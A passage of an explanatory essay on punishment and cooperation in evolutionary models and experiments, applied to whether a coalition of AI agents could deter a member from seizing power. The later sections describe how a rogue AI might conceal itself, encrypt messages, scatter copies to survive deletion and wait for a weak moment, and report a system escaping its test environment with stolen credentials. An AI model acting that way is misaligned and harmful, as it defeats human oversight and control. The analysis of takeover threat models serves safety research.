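The fall in each punisher's cost as more join matters just as much. If a were 1, the total cost would stay the same however many joined, and punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. The steeper fall in the model is plausible in a fight, where numbers protect each fighter. It is less plausible in a boycott, because each member gives up its own dealings with the offender no matter how many others do the same. If the agents in the computing pool refused an offender's jobs, each additional refusal would increase the penalty but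 would not reduce the cost to the other agents.

Boyd and colleagues also assume that only defectors suffer punishment. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) drops that assumption, and its title states the result. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, go further and allow every possible strategy in their game, including defectors who coordinate to punish cooperators. Coordinated punishment still emerges, but antisocial and opportunistic members limit its stability.

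### Reputation and exclusion

A punisher may earn back what it spent if other members prefer to deal with those who punish defectors. The contributor that spent 5 tokens in the four-player game would break even if its reputation brought in 5 tokens' worth of extra business, which members who never punished would not get. This works only if others can see who punished and agree that the target deserved it, because otherwise a member could earn the same reputation by attacking someone unpopular.

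Excluding a defector can cost the excluders nothing. Suppose the three contributors in the four-player game expel the free-rider and keep playing. Their 60 tokens still grow to 96, but they now split the total three ways instead of four, so each earns 32 instead of 24. The free-rider drops from 44 to the 20 it can earn alone. Compared with the 32 it would have earned if everyone had contributed, it gained 12 tokens in the round it defected and loses 12 in every later round.

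That calculation assumes the project works as well with three members as with four. Part of the computing pool's benefit comes from filling idle time with different companies' jobs, so the factor would probably fall when a member left. The remaining three would still gain from the expulsion as long as the factor stayed above 1.2, but below that they would do better to tolerate the free-rider.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which purely selfish people sustain cooperation by ostracizing defectors. The players face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Ostracizing a defector is in each member's own interest. The players therefore cooperate in every round except the last, when there are no later rounds to exclude anyone from.

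Members may also exclude themselves. Christoph Hauert and colleagues modeled people who can opt out of the common project and live by some solitary activity instead. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) explains that this option allows punishers to spread even when they are rare. Solitary people take over a population of defectors, and cooperators can then replace the solitary people. But cooperation doesn't last, because the population keeps cycling between cooperating, defecting and opting out.

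### Gavrilets's models of coalitions against bullies

The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets argues in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* that a bystander has a selfish reason to intervene against a bully, because the bully's gain makes him a stronger rival. Without this reason, the bystander would seem to have even less cause to intervene than against a free-rider, who takes from a common pot, since the bully takes from only one victim.

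Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* gives the example of three people who each have one unit of food and a third of the group's offspring. A takes B's unit, leaving A with 2, B with 0 and C with 1. If offspring were proportional to food, C would still have a third of them. But if reproductive success rises with the square of a person's food, A scores 4 and C scores 1, so A has 80% of the offspring and C's share falls to 20%, even though C has as much food as before.

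The general formula for person i's share, where R is the resources each person holds, is:

share of reproduction = R<sub>i</sub><sup>β</sup> / (sum of everyone's R<sup>β</sup>)

Whenever β is above 1, moving resources from a poor member to a rich one hurts everybody else, though less as the group grows. In a group of ten with β = 2, a similar theft lowers each bystander's share only from 10% to 8.3%.

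In the full model, group members differ in strength. Whenever one finds food, another challenges this owner for it. Both decide whether to fight, and one bystander decides whether to help the owner. Each person inherits separate tendencies to fight as an owner, a challenger and a helper. Helping never brings an immediate net benefit. Gavrilets simulated 200 groups of ten people under many combinations of costs, errors and values of β to see whether a tendency to help would evolve anyway.

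Helping evolved when two people fighting together were far stronger than the sum of their strengths. The model calculates a coalition's strength by multiplying its members' average strength by n<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of members. Helping needed an α of about 3 or more. At 3, two equal partners are eight times as strong as one alone. Helping also evolved more readily in small groups, in groups that began with a steep hierarchy, and where people could judge one another's strength accurately. Once helping evolved, bullying fell dramatically but did not disappear.

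This result requires no kinship, reputation or repayment of favours. But the model includes only one bystander per fight, so nobody can wait for another witness to step in, which removes much of the second-order free-riding that makes punishment hard to explain. The model also leaves out language and culture, because Gavrilets wanted to explain instincts that came before them. The bystander's motive for helping the victim depends on competition for shares, so an AI agent would have the same motive only if it lost something when another agent got ahead.

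An earlier paper, *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008), modeled larger alliances. How much a member liked another determined how likely it was to help that member in a fight, and members did not calculate whether helping would benefit them. Members who won together liked each other more, opponents liked each other less, and these feelings faded with time. A coalition's strength rose with the square of the number of fighters in it.

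In the simulations, a small increase in group size, in how many fights members noticed, or in how long they remembered them could abruptly produce at least one strong alliance where there had been none. Members of a strong alliance could dominate everyone outside it, so the group did not necessarily become equal. But if newcomers inherited the friendships of a parent or role model, the largest alliance could absorb the whole group within several generations, and its members then did about equally well whatever their strength.

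That unity could also be fragile. In some runs, the alliance stayed fairly stable while at least one person was outside it, then broke up through internal quarrels soon after the last outsider joined. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing intelligence took humans, but not other apes, past the threshold, though they acknowledge that nobody has measured where humans or other apes lie relative to it. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* criticises the model for having no explicit link to language, which Boehm and Wrangham both consider essential to collective action against bullies.

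### What people do in the laboratory

In 1996, Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish when they had nothing to gain. Their 112 participants played the same four-player game, with 20 tokens and a factor of 1.6. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the computer reshuffled the groups after every round.

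When punishment was allowed, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them penalty points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, but further points cost more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total. Punishing as a group therefore cost less. Three players who each gave a free-rider two points paid 6 tokens in total, while one player who gave all six points paid 12.

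A selfish player would never pay for punishment in the last round, and others who foresaw this would have no reason to fear punishment in earlier rounds either. Economic theory therefore predicted no contributions in any version of the game. These were the average contributions out of 20:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
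|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among players in stable groups, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment, which suggests that the threat alone had an effect.

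Players punished larger offences more heavily. In stable groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings for the round by about two thirds. Participants never learned who had punished whom, so nobody could have punished to build a reputation. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), the same researchers concluded that anger and other negative emotions towards defectors drive this punishment.

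Punishment can increase cooperation without making a group richer. In the reshuffled groups, the rise from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens increased the four players' combined earnings by about 19 tokens a round, before the cost of punishment. Each penalty point cost the punisher and a typical target nearly 4 tokens between them, so five points a round would have used up the gain. Boyd and colleagues report that punishment often costs more than it gains in experiments where participants cannot coordinate, but often raises average earnings when they can communicate or coordinate.

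People may at first avoid groups that allow punishment and later come to prefer them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose before each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Most started in the group without sanctions, but contributions there collapsed, and nearly everyone eventually moved to the other group, where contributions were high. Because participants chose their group, this experiment is better evidence that people will accept enforcement than experiments that imposed it.

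The threat of expulsion can work too. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups expel members by majority vote. Contributions rose almost to the maximum, although the groups expelled only a few people. Requiring a majority also prevents one angry member from imposing the penalty alone, which individual punishment allows, but it does not protect a cooperator whom most of the group dislikes.

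### When punishment hits the wrong people

Some people punish those who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable participant groups around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial proportion paid to punish people more generous than themselves, even though they benefited from that generosity.

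In some places this antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. The journalist Sharon Begley reports in *Human nature the world over not so fast* that the most cooperative participants contributed 90% of their tokens on average and the least cooperative 29%. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that opportunities to punish benefit a society only when it also has strong norms of cooperation. Their evidence is a correlation between countries, though, so it does not establish that weak norms cause antisocial punishment.

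Begley describes antisocial punishment as revenge by free-riders, which is probably part of the explanation. People may also punish anyone who departs from what most of the group does, which would lead them to punish cooperators where free-riding is normal. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying how often participants' partners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. People punished cooperators in a mostly defecting population much less than they punished defectors in a mostly cooperating one. They also punished cooperators more when cooperation was common than when it was rare, whereas a simple urge to enforce conformity would produce the opposite.

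Retaliation can stop people from punishing. Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which punished players could retaliate against their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups without punishment, even though free-riding was common in those groups. In most other experiments, punishers are anonymous or their targets cannot retaliate, so those experiments probably make peer punishment look safer than it is.

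### Where theory and experiment agree

Groups that stay together do better in both models and experiments. In the coordinated-punishment model, members lose a lot at the start and recover it over many later rounds, so a group that soon broke up would end with a net loss. In the laboratory, stable groups contributed much more than reshuffled ones. They also had time to develop a shared standard, while contributions in the reshuffled groups still varied widely in the last round.

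Coordination also helps in both, as does a target that cannot fight back. Boyd and colleagues build that weakness into their model by having the cost of punishment fall as more punishers join, and Nikiforakis's experiment indicates how badly punishment can go when targets can retaliate. Before acting, an enforcer should therefore know that enough others will join, and the group should protect it afterwards.

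The clearest conflict is over whether people will punish alone. The punishers in the model wait until they have enough partners, and selfish players never punish strangers they won't meet again. Many of Fehr and Gächter's participants punished without knowing whether anyone else would, and in groups that dissolved straight afterwards. Anger can lead someone to punish first, which the theory has trouble explaining, but it can also lead people to punish when doing so leaves the whole group worse off.

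Theory and experiment also differ over whom members punish. Many models allow members to punish only defectors, and in those models punishment helps the group. In experiments, however, people in several cities punished cooperators. Models that include this behaviour fit the experiments better, and they give less reason to expect coordinated enforcement to last. Requiring several members to agree before punishing anyone would restrain a lone vengeful punisher, but in a group where most members defect, the defectors could use the rule to punish cooperators together.

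## Could a coalition of AI agents deter a member from seizing power?

A coalition of AI agents could deter a member from seizing power if the coalition were almost certain to stop the attempt and the member knew it. A free-rider in the public goods game gains only a few tokens, and the other players can still punish it in the next round. A member that seizes power may gain control of everything, and then nobody can punish it, so even a small chance of success can be tempting.

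*Defect or cooperate*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines ten equally powerful AIs loose on the internet, each controlling a tenth of the available computers. They have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves. If one breaks the agreement, the others form a "posse" to disable it. One of the ten, Clippy, cares only about how many paperclips exist and for how long. The post argues that even Clippy should cooperate if the posse is good enough, at least until the AIs can leave Earth and head for separate stars.

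This argument doesn't require the AIs to care about one another. Calmettes and Weiss (2017) reached a similar result for people in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*. The individuals in their model want only to dominate and to avoid being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets the resentful ones unite, and the group switches abruptly from a hierarchy to a coalition of everyone.

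Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader proposal in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applies Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy to AIs and calls the result a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective that alone may use force. Many AIs with different goals would delegate power to it in return for protection and order, and people would help them set it up. Hendrycks thinks this may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, since laws do little when nobody can enforce them. The internet's designers ignored security at first, and engineers have been patching it ever since, so he wants developers to build the infrastructure for open cooperation early.

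The comparison with Boehm is loose because members of a foraging band keep their power and use it together, while Hobbes's subjects give theirs to a sovereign. If a Leviathan concentrated force in a few agents, something else would have to restrain them. Hendrycks also warns that the AIs might collude against people, so he would keep the coalition dependent on people, as reef corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. He admits that people may have little to offer advanced AIs in return.

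### How certain the coalition has to be

Clippy's choice depends on two probabilities. F is the chance that its grab for everything succeeds. G is the chance that it keeps its tenth if it cooperates, because nobody else's grab succeeds either. Clippy does better by cooperating when G is more than ten times F. The post works through three levels of posse efficiency, which give these expected shares of all resources:

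| Chance that the posse stops a defector | Clippy's expected share if it defects | Clippy's expected share if it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

A posse that wins nine times out of ten is just short of good enough. The post stops at ten members, but the same reasoning extends to any number. If there are n equal members and the coalition stops a defector with probability p, cooperating is better when:

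p / n > 1 − p, which is the same as p > n / (n + 1)

To deter a member from seizing power, the coalition in the four-agent computing pool would need to stop 80% of attempts. The required rate rises to about 91% with ten members, 99% with a hundred and 99.9% with a thousand. Each new member reduces everyone's share while the gain from taking over stays the same, so a larger coalition deters its members only if it is also more reliable.

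The formula assumes that a successful defector gets everything and a failed one gets nothing. It also assumes that members know p, that ten times the resources are worth ten times as much to each member, and that some other member will try to seize power if this one doesn't. If Clippy were sure that nobody else would try, the threshold for ten members would fall slightly, to 90%.

The post calls its example pessimistic because the example treats the ten AIs' goals as completely incompatible. In practice, some uses of the same resources might serve several AIs at once. If cooperating were worth a fifth of everything to Clippy instead of a tenth, an 83% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

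Cooperation also has to be safe for the suspect member. Clippy may expect the others to demand its source code, discover what it wants and destroy it, and it would then lose little by striking first. The post suggests that the others could instead let Clippy keep making paperclips if it adds a rule against harming humanity to its values. This offer strengthens deterrence because it gives a suspect member something to lose.

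### When one member is stronger

Real AIs would not be equally powerful. A member that already holds a share s of all resources gives up more by gambling, so a less reliable coalition might deter it:

p > 1 / (1 + s)

The threshold falls from 80% for a member with a quarter of the resources to 67% for one with half. But a stronger member is also harder to stop, which can easily outweigh the lower threshold.

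Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total power. A member with a quarter of the power would then win everything a quarter of the time, so attempting a takeover is worth, on average, exactly the share it already has. Cooperating is worth no more than that, and less if someone else might attempt a takeover. Under this rule, the coalition gives no member a reason to refrain from attempting a takeover, however power is divided.

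Deterrence therefore requires the coalition to be more effective than its share of power alone would make it. Gavrilets and colleagues assumed something like this when they let a coalition's strength rise with the square of the number of fighters. If the odds of winning likewise depend on the square of each side's power, the results are:

| Member's share of power | Success rate needed to deter it | Coalition's actual success rate |
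|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 25% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% | 71% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |

Deterrence fails once a member holds about 38% of the power. Hendrycks writes that a Leviathan works as long as no single agent is stronger than the rest combined, but that condition only makes the coalition likely to win a fight. A member with 40% would probably lose, yet would still do better, on average, by trying to seize power. Hendrycks adds that a few often hold much of the power and wealth, as when eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity.

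The table also assumes that every other member joins in. If half of the coalition's strength stays out of a fight against a member with 25% of the power, the coalition's chance of success drops from 90% to 69%, below the 80% it needs. Second-order free-riding could therefore remove the deterrent.

A member that grows faster than the others can become too strong to deter. *Defect or cooperate* compares an AI that improves by 20% in each period with rivals that improve by 10%. If ten members start out equal and the squared rule applies, the faster one would be beyond deterrence after 20 periods and stronger than the other nine combined after 26. An AI that doubled its power each period would be beyond deterrence after three. The agreement in the post forbids fast growth, so the coalition can act while the offender is still weak, if it notices in time.

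### Surprise and concealment

A member that wants to seize power can choose when to act. The post gives Clippy values under which a paperclip today is worth only a millionth more than one a year from now, so waiting a thousand years would reduce the value of its paperclips by about a tenth of one percent. An AI this patient has no reason to rush into an attempt with poor odds, but it can also wait until the coalition is distracted or divided. A coalition that succeeds 99% of the time on average therefore does not deter a member that can recognise when that figure has fallen to 80%.

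Until that moment, the member may behave perfectly. Hendrycks quotes Boehm's remark that human predators "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies", though they still pass those tendencies on to their children. Over thousands of generations of punishment, people have learned to restrain themselves when they might be caught, and Hendrycks expects capable AIs to learn the same. The coalition's record of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what its members would do if nobody could stop them.

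The next post in the LessWrong series, *Environments for killing AIs*, considers three ways to catch a cheating AI. The other AIs could copy its code and study it, monitor all the data going in and out of its machines, or look for signs of abilities it is not supposed to have. An AI can hinder the first method by writing code that is hard to understand, and the second by encrypting its messages or spreading itself over computers nobody knows about.

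The post proposes reversing the burden of proof. The coalition would treat every AI as rogue unless it kept itself open to inspection, which includes slowing its development and message traffic to a pace the inspector can follow. This removes the advantage of being cleverer than the inspector, but it works only on AIs that have joined. A newcomer could stay hidden and improve itself without limits until it overtook the rest. To catch it, the coalition would also need a "Watcher" that can see most of the hardware such an AI could use.

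A Watcher like that would also be dangerous. It would need access to the members' code and private encryption keys, and it would have to understand AIs that may be more intelligent than it is. The post raises the question of who would guard the guards but doesn't resolve it. In terms of the calculation, the coalition would have created an agent that is far harder to stop than any ordinary member because of its access.

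### Whether exclusion can stop an AI

Nobody has shown how a coalition would destroy or confine a program that can copy itself. One reader of *Defect or cooperate* saw little point in the rest of the scheme without an explanation of how an AI would be killed.

*Environments for killing AIs*, from the same series, describes how hard it would be to destroy a hunted AI. The AI sends encrypted copies of itself to file-sharing networks and hides small programs on hacked machines to reassemble it later. It might also pay an unsuspecting person to keep a disc and run it on a set date. Film studios face a similar problem when they try to remove a pirated film from every computer that has downloaded it. Even if governments ordered everyone to switch off and reinstall every computer on Earth, a copy would probably survive, perhaps in a hospital with its own power supply or on a gamer's infected memory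 stick.

The post therefore uses "kill" to mean anything that stops an AI from being a threat, including rewriting its code or forcing it to surrender. Its most practical option is to limit the rogue's computing power so that it improves more slowly than the coalition does. Most devices are too weak to help a large distributed program. The post estimates that, as of 2013, about a million local networks were worth guarding, such as those of offices and universities. If their owners rented out idle machines through a central system, they would notice when machines went missing and could disconnect them.

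A sceptical commenter replied that a rogue able to survive deletion would also find its way back online. Deterrence would then be harder, because a failed defector would keep something. If Clippy could go into hiding with 5% of all resources after a failed attempt, the coalition would need to stop 95% of attempts, instead of 91%, to deter it. If Clippy could keep its full 10%, no threat would deter it. A survivor could also try again. A coalition that stops each attempt 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row.

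How easily an AI can be starved of resources depends on what it needs to run. A small program can survive on a neglected laptop, but a large model needs specialised chips, which are fewer and easier to track. Many agents don't have their own copy of a model and instead send each request to a company's servers. The company can stop such an agent by refusing its requests, wherever the rest of its software runs, unless the agent has stolen a copy of the model.

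In *What Does AI Want?*, another commenter replied to Boudry by citing a recent incident in which a system running OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter said the system used stolen credentials and moved its control channel between public services over a weekend. Agents can evidently make themselves hard to cut off from outside, though the commenter didn't describe the system copying its models.

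Cutting off an AI may also do too much harm to those who do it. Hendrycks argues in TIME that AIs may become part of power grids and other vital systems, so that disabling them would do more damage than people are willing to accept. He also expects people to depend most on the AIs that are hardest to turn off.

### Would AIs try to seize power?

Hendrycks thinks a Leviathan is necessary because he expects selfish AIs to become common. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how many descendants an individual leaves. AI development has all three, because systems differ and developers base new systems on old ones, copying the most successful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* concludes that competition will favour AIs that deceive people and gather power, because they will get results without their users detecting how.

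Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but reject the conclusion. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind. Dogs evolved under the same three conditions, and most breeds are gentle because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. People still decide which AIs to develop and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness.

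The philosophers Boudry and Friederich qualify this reassurance. AI has more uses than aircraft and more ways to go wrong, and engineers understand much less about how it works. An army could breed AIs for lethality, and those AIs would still count as domesticated. They also agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if AIs went feral, which they define as copying themselves without human control.

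Hendrycks answered part of this criticism in advance. He argues that people under competitive pressure are not free to choose the safest AIs, so it makes little difference whether the process is called artificial or natural selection. A company that removes selfish traits from its AIs may lose to one that leaves them in. Aviation suggests that regulation can change which products succeed, but an AI's deception is harder to see than a plane crash, and its users may never learn of it.

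In a similar exchange in 2026, Boudry argued that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels had overstated how soon evolving AIs could become a danger. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave threat does not justify delaying affordable protection. Boudry objects that this principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology. He also denies that today's AIs have interests of their own, since a deployed model's survival does not depend on whom it deceives. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

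The dispute began with very little formal work. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, criticised Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where a model would have been more useful. Researchers have since built several models. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits people somewhat reduces an AI's immediate reproduction, but selection can still favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because the mixture grows faster in the long run. This result fits neither the view that selection makes AIs selfish nor the view that it makes them docile.

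*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) describes an experiment with markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents used the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose instructions were a varied copy of a successful agent's. In one market, agents paid for every token (a fragment of text) they produced but lost nothing for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, their token use halved and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because careful working takes more text. None of the agents knew the payment rule, so they could not have planned these changes.

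The researchers set that market's rule themselves, yet the market still changed a trait that the rule didn't cover. This weakens the comparison with breeders, who could at least see whether a dog was gentle. But carelessness at arithmetic is very different from a drive to dominate, and few real customers would keep paying for wrong answers. The result may matter more for the coalition than for the defector, because watching other agents also uses tokens, and a market that doesn't pay for monitoring could favour members that do less and less of it.

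The coalition would be useful whoever is right about evolution, because one power-seeking AI is enough to create the problem. Such an AI could come from a malicious user or a flaw in training. An AI might also seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an argument Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside. The dispute does affect what kind of coalition people should want. Boudry expects "docile and fully domesticated AIs" will have to hunt down feral ones. That would be a police force under human control, and nobody would need to deter its members if they really wanted nothing for themselves.

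### How hierarchy returned among humans

Human history offers some support for the idea that coalitions can restrain powerful individuals. A reader of *Defect or cooperate* observed that billions of people compete for resources and no one has taken over very much for very long. But the reader suspected that other limits mattered more than coalitions: people die, are extremely fragile, can't improve themselves much, and gain less from each addition to their power than from the last.

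Humans are fragile enough that a weak man with a poisoned arrow could end a tyranny overnight, and old age ended the tyrannies that no one overthrew. An AI with backups has neither weakness. Deterrence is also easier when each addition of power is worth less than the last. By the deterrence formula, if taking over is worth k times as much to a member as its ordinary share, the coalition needs a success rate above k / (k + 1). If a bully in a band of 25 could use only three people's portions of meat because he couldn't store the rest, the coalition would need to stop him more than 75% of the time. If he could keep and use everything the band produced, it would need to stop him more than 96% of the time.

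Something like this change happened when people settled down, and it completed the roughly U-shaped history that Boehm set out to explain. According to *The economics of early inequality*, almost everyone lived in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago. Natural resources were open to everyone in these bands. By 5,000 years ago the first states had arisen in Mesopotamia and Egypt, with elites who controlled access to land and inherited their privileges.

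*An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities* argues that among hunter-gatherers, each person's physical effort limited how much others could take from them. Once agriculture raised output, people could gain much more by forcing others to work. A field or a granary is also easier to guard than a hunting range. A leader who controlled stored food could feed armed followers, so a coalition that might have ambushed one man in his sleep now had to defeat a small army.

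Human genes reflect the size of the resulting inequality. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes a period between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago when, judging by Y chromosomes, the effective number of women in the breeding population was up to 17 times that of men. This imbalance is consistent with changes in social organisation that let some men leave far more descendants than others.

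Hierarchy could also grow without anyone seizing power. *Playing the political game* presents a model in which cooperation makes groups larger, and larger groups find it harder to negotiate their rules, so members do better by letting a few people decide. Settlements at Mesa Verde, in the south-western United States, fit this pattern, with more evidence of hierarchy as their populations grew. A coalition of thousands of AI agents would have the same reason to delegate decisions, and the agents it chose might become impossible to stop.

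The early part of the U is uncertain. *Whither dominance?* discusses Singh and Glowacki's objections to it, and *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. If the critics are right, coalitions failed earlier and more often, perhaps wherever food was plentiful enough to be worth controlling.

Stored wealth did not always defeat such coalitions, as the Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok show. But AI agents would be in a position closer to that of early states than that of a mobile band. They can accumulate money and computing power without limit, and data centres are as easy to guard as granaries. An AI with spare computing power can also run more copies of itself, which would give it followers it doesn't need to persuade. Capping how much computing power any one member and its copies may control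 would therefore deter a seizure of power more than adding members to the coalition would.

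## How would agents detect, remember and exclude defectors?

Agents could detect defectors by checking one another's work for pay, remember them in private or shared records, and exclude them by refusing to deal with them again. Researchers have designed and simulated systems for each task, and several work well against defectors that keep the same name. Most are vulnerable to defectors that can return under a new name or pose as many separate agents.

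### Paying agents to check one another

Checking is also subject to second-order free-riding, since members can leave the work to others. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) proposes paying members to do it. Its example is an open project such as Wikipedia, whose standards people must interpret. The project cannot simply reward monitors for producing evidence, because nobody can prove that an article is unbalanced, and if it rewarded every accusation, monitors would accuse everyone.

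The scheme runs on tokens that are useful only inside the project. An agent needs tokens to submit work and earns them by monitoring. For each submission, the system picks a committee at random from the agents that have volunteered. Each monitor votes on whether the submission is acceptable, and the system publishes it if more than half vote yes. The monitors and the author then settle up:

| Monitor's vote | Committee's decision | Payment |
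|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Publish | None |
| Acceptable | Reject | Monitor pays the author 1 token |
| Unacceptable | Publish | Monitor pays the author 1 token |
| Unacceptable | Reject | Author pays the monitor a reward |

The reward depends on how rare bad submissions are. Suppose 5% are bad, each monitor misjudges one submission in ten, and committees have ten members. The formula sets the reward at about 19 tokens. A monitor that rejects everything unread loses 1 token on 95% of submissions and gains 19 on the other 5%, so on average it earns nothing. A monitor that accepts everything unread never gains and sometimes loses. One that reads each submission and votes honestly earns about 0.75 tokens per submission.

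This method, known as peer prediction, rewards monitors for agreeing with one another, on the theory that careful readers usually agree. But if every monitor always voted "acceptable" without reading carefully, they would also agree, and none would gain by voting differently. Alechina and colleagues expect monitors to vote honestly anyway, because most members want the standards upheld.

Ten monitors that each make mistakes 10% of the time would publish a bad submission less than once in 2,000 times. The system can save effort by asking five monitors first and adding five more only if fewer than four agree. It then needs fewer than 5.5 monitors on average, and errors remain very rare. A committee of ten is worthwhile only if the burden of each check on the monitor is less than a tenth of what a published submission is worth to its author.

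These error rates hold only if monitors make mistakes independently. Ten copies of one model might all misread a submission in the same way, and the committee would be wrong as often as a single monitor. The payments would make this worse, because a monitor that noticed the mistake would lose a token for voting against the others.

The scheme can also deter authors who post bad work on purpose. Suppose a published honest contribution is worth 1 to its author and successful vandalism is worth 3. If authors judge their own work correctly 95% of the time and the committee makes mistakes on 1% of submissions, an attempt at vandalism is worth 0.18 on average, while an honest attempt is worth 0.94.

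An offender loses the submission and the tokens it must pay the monitors, but the scheme imposes no further punishment and records no past conduct beyond each agent's token balance. Alechina and colleagues avoided fines because an agent in an open system can leave and rejoin under another name instead of paying. An agent with a large token debt could escape the same way, though they expect such debts to be extremely rare.

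Honest newcomers bear part of the cost. In the example with 19-token rewards, if nine of ten monitors reject a submission, its author pays about 170 tokens, even if the mistake was innocent. A newcomer with no tokens would have to monitor about 225 submissions to save that much.

Random selection gives some protection against collusion. If ten of 500 volunteers are working together, the chance that two or more are chosen for the same ten-member committee is below 1.5%. But if the ten could register another 490 identities, they would control about half of a committee's seats on average.

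In the computing pool, a committee like this could judge whether an agent was right to hold back hours for a client's emergency. But the pool has only four agents, too few for random selection to protect anyone, so it would need to borrow monitors from a larger population.

### Remembering who defected

The token scheme treats an agent's first offence and its fiftieth alike, but a reputation system need not. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built one called RepuNet, in which each agent keeps its own records. It works as follows:

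1. After two agents interact, each writes a short description of the other's conduct and scores it from −1 to 1. Each also writes an assessment of its own reputation.
2. Each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible partner.
3. Each agent decides whether to gossip about the other to a third agent.
4. The listener updates its own record of the agent under discussion, and may drop that agent as a partner.

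The language model makes all these judgements in response to prompts, without a formula for scoring conduct. No central body can expel agents, so a defector loses its partners one at a time as each decides to cut ties. Gossip can lead an agent to end a relationship but not to start one, because agents can only link to others they have met.

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents, all running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Some agents were told to care about the group and others to look after themselves. In the first scenario, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

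In the second scenario, each agent decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme that helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, one agent proposed how to share the returns on another's investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the proposer then chose whether to honour the agreement.

These were the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds, from five runs of each scenario:

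| Scenario | Full RepuNet | Without gossip | Without reputations | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
| Energy saving | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left defectors isolated. But the experiment does not show that fear of isolation made agents cooperate, because the "without reputations" condition removed agents' assessments of themselves as well as their records of others. Asking an agent to describe its own reputation may have been enough to make it behave better, even if other agents had been unable to cut ties with it.

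Gossip added only two to four percentage points. About 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving scenario, where agents praised one another's public spirit. Members of foraging bands also used gossip to warn one another about violent or stingy people. Agents in a group of 20 can learn about most of the others directly, so warnings would probably matter more in a population of thousands, where most encounters are between strangers.

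### When defectors use the reporting system

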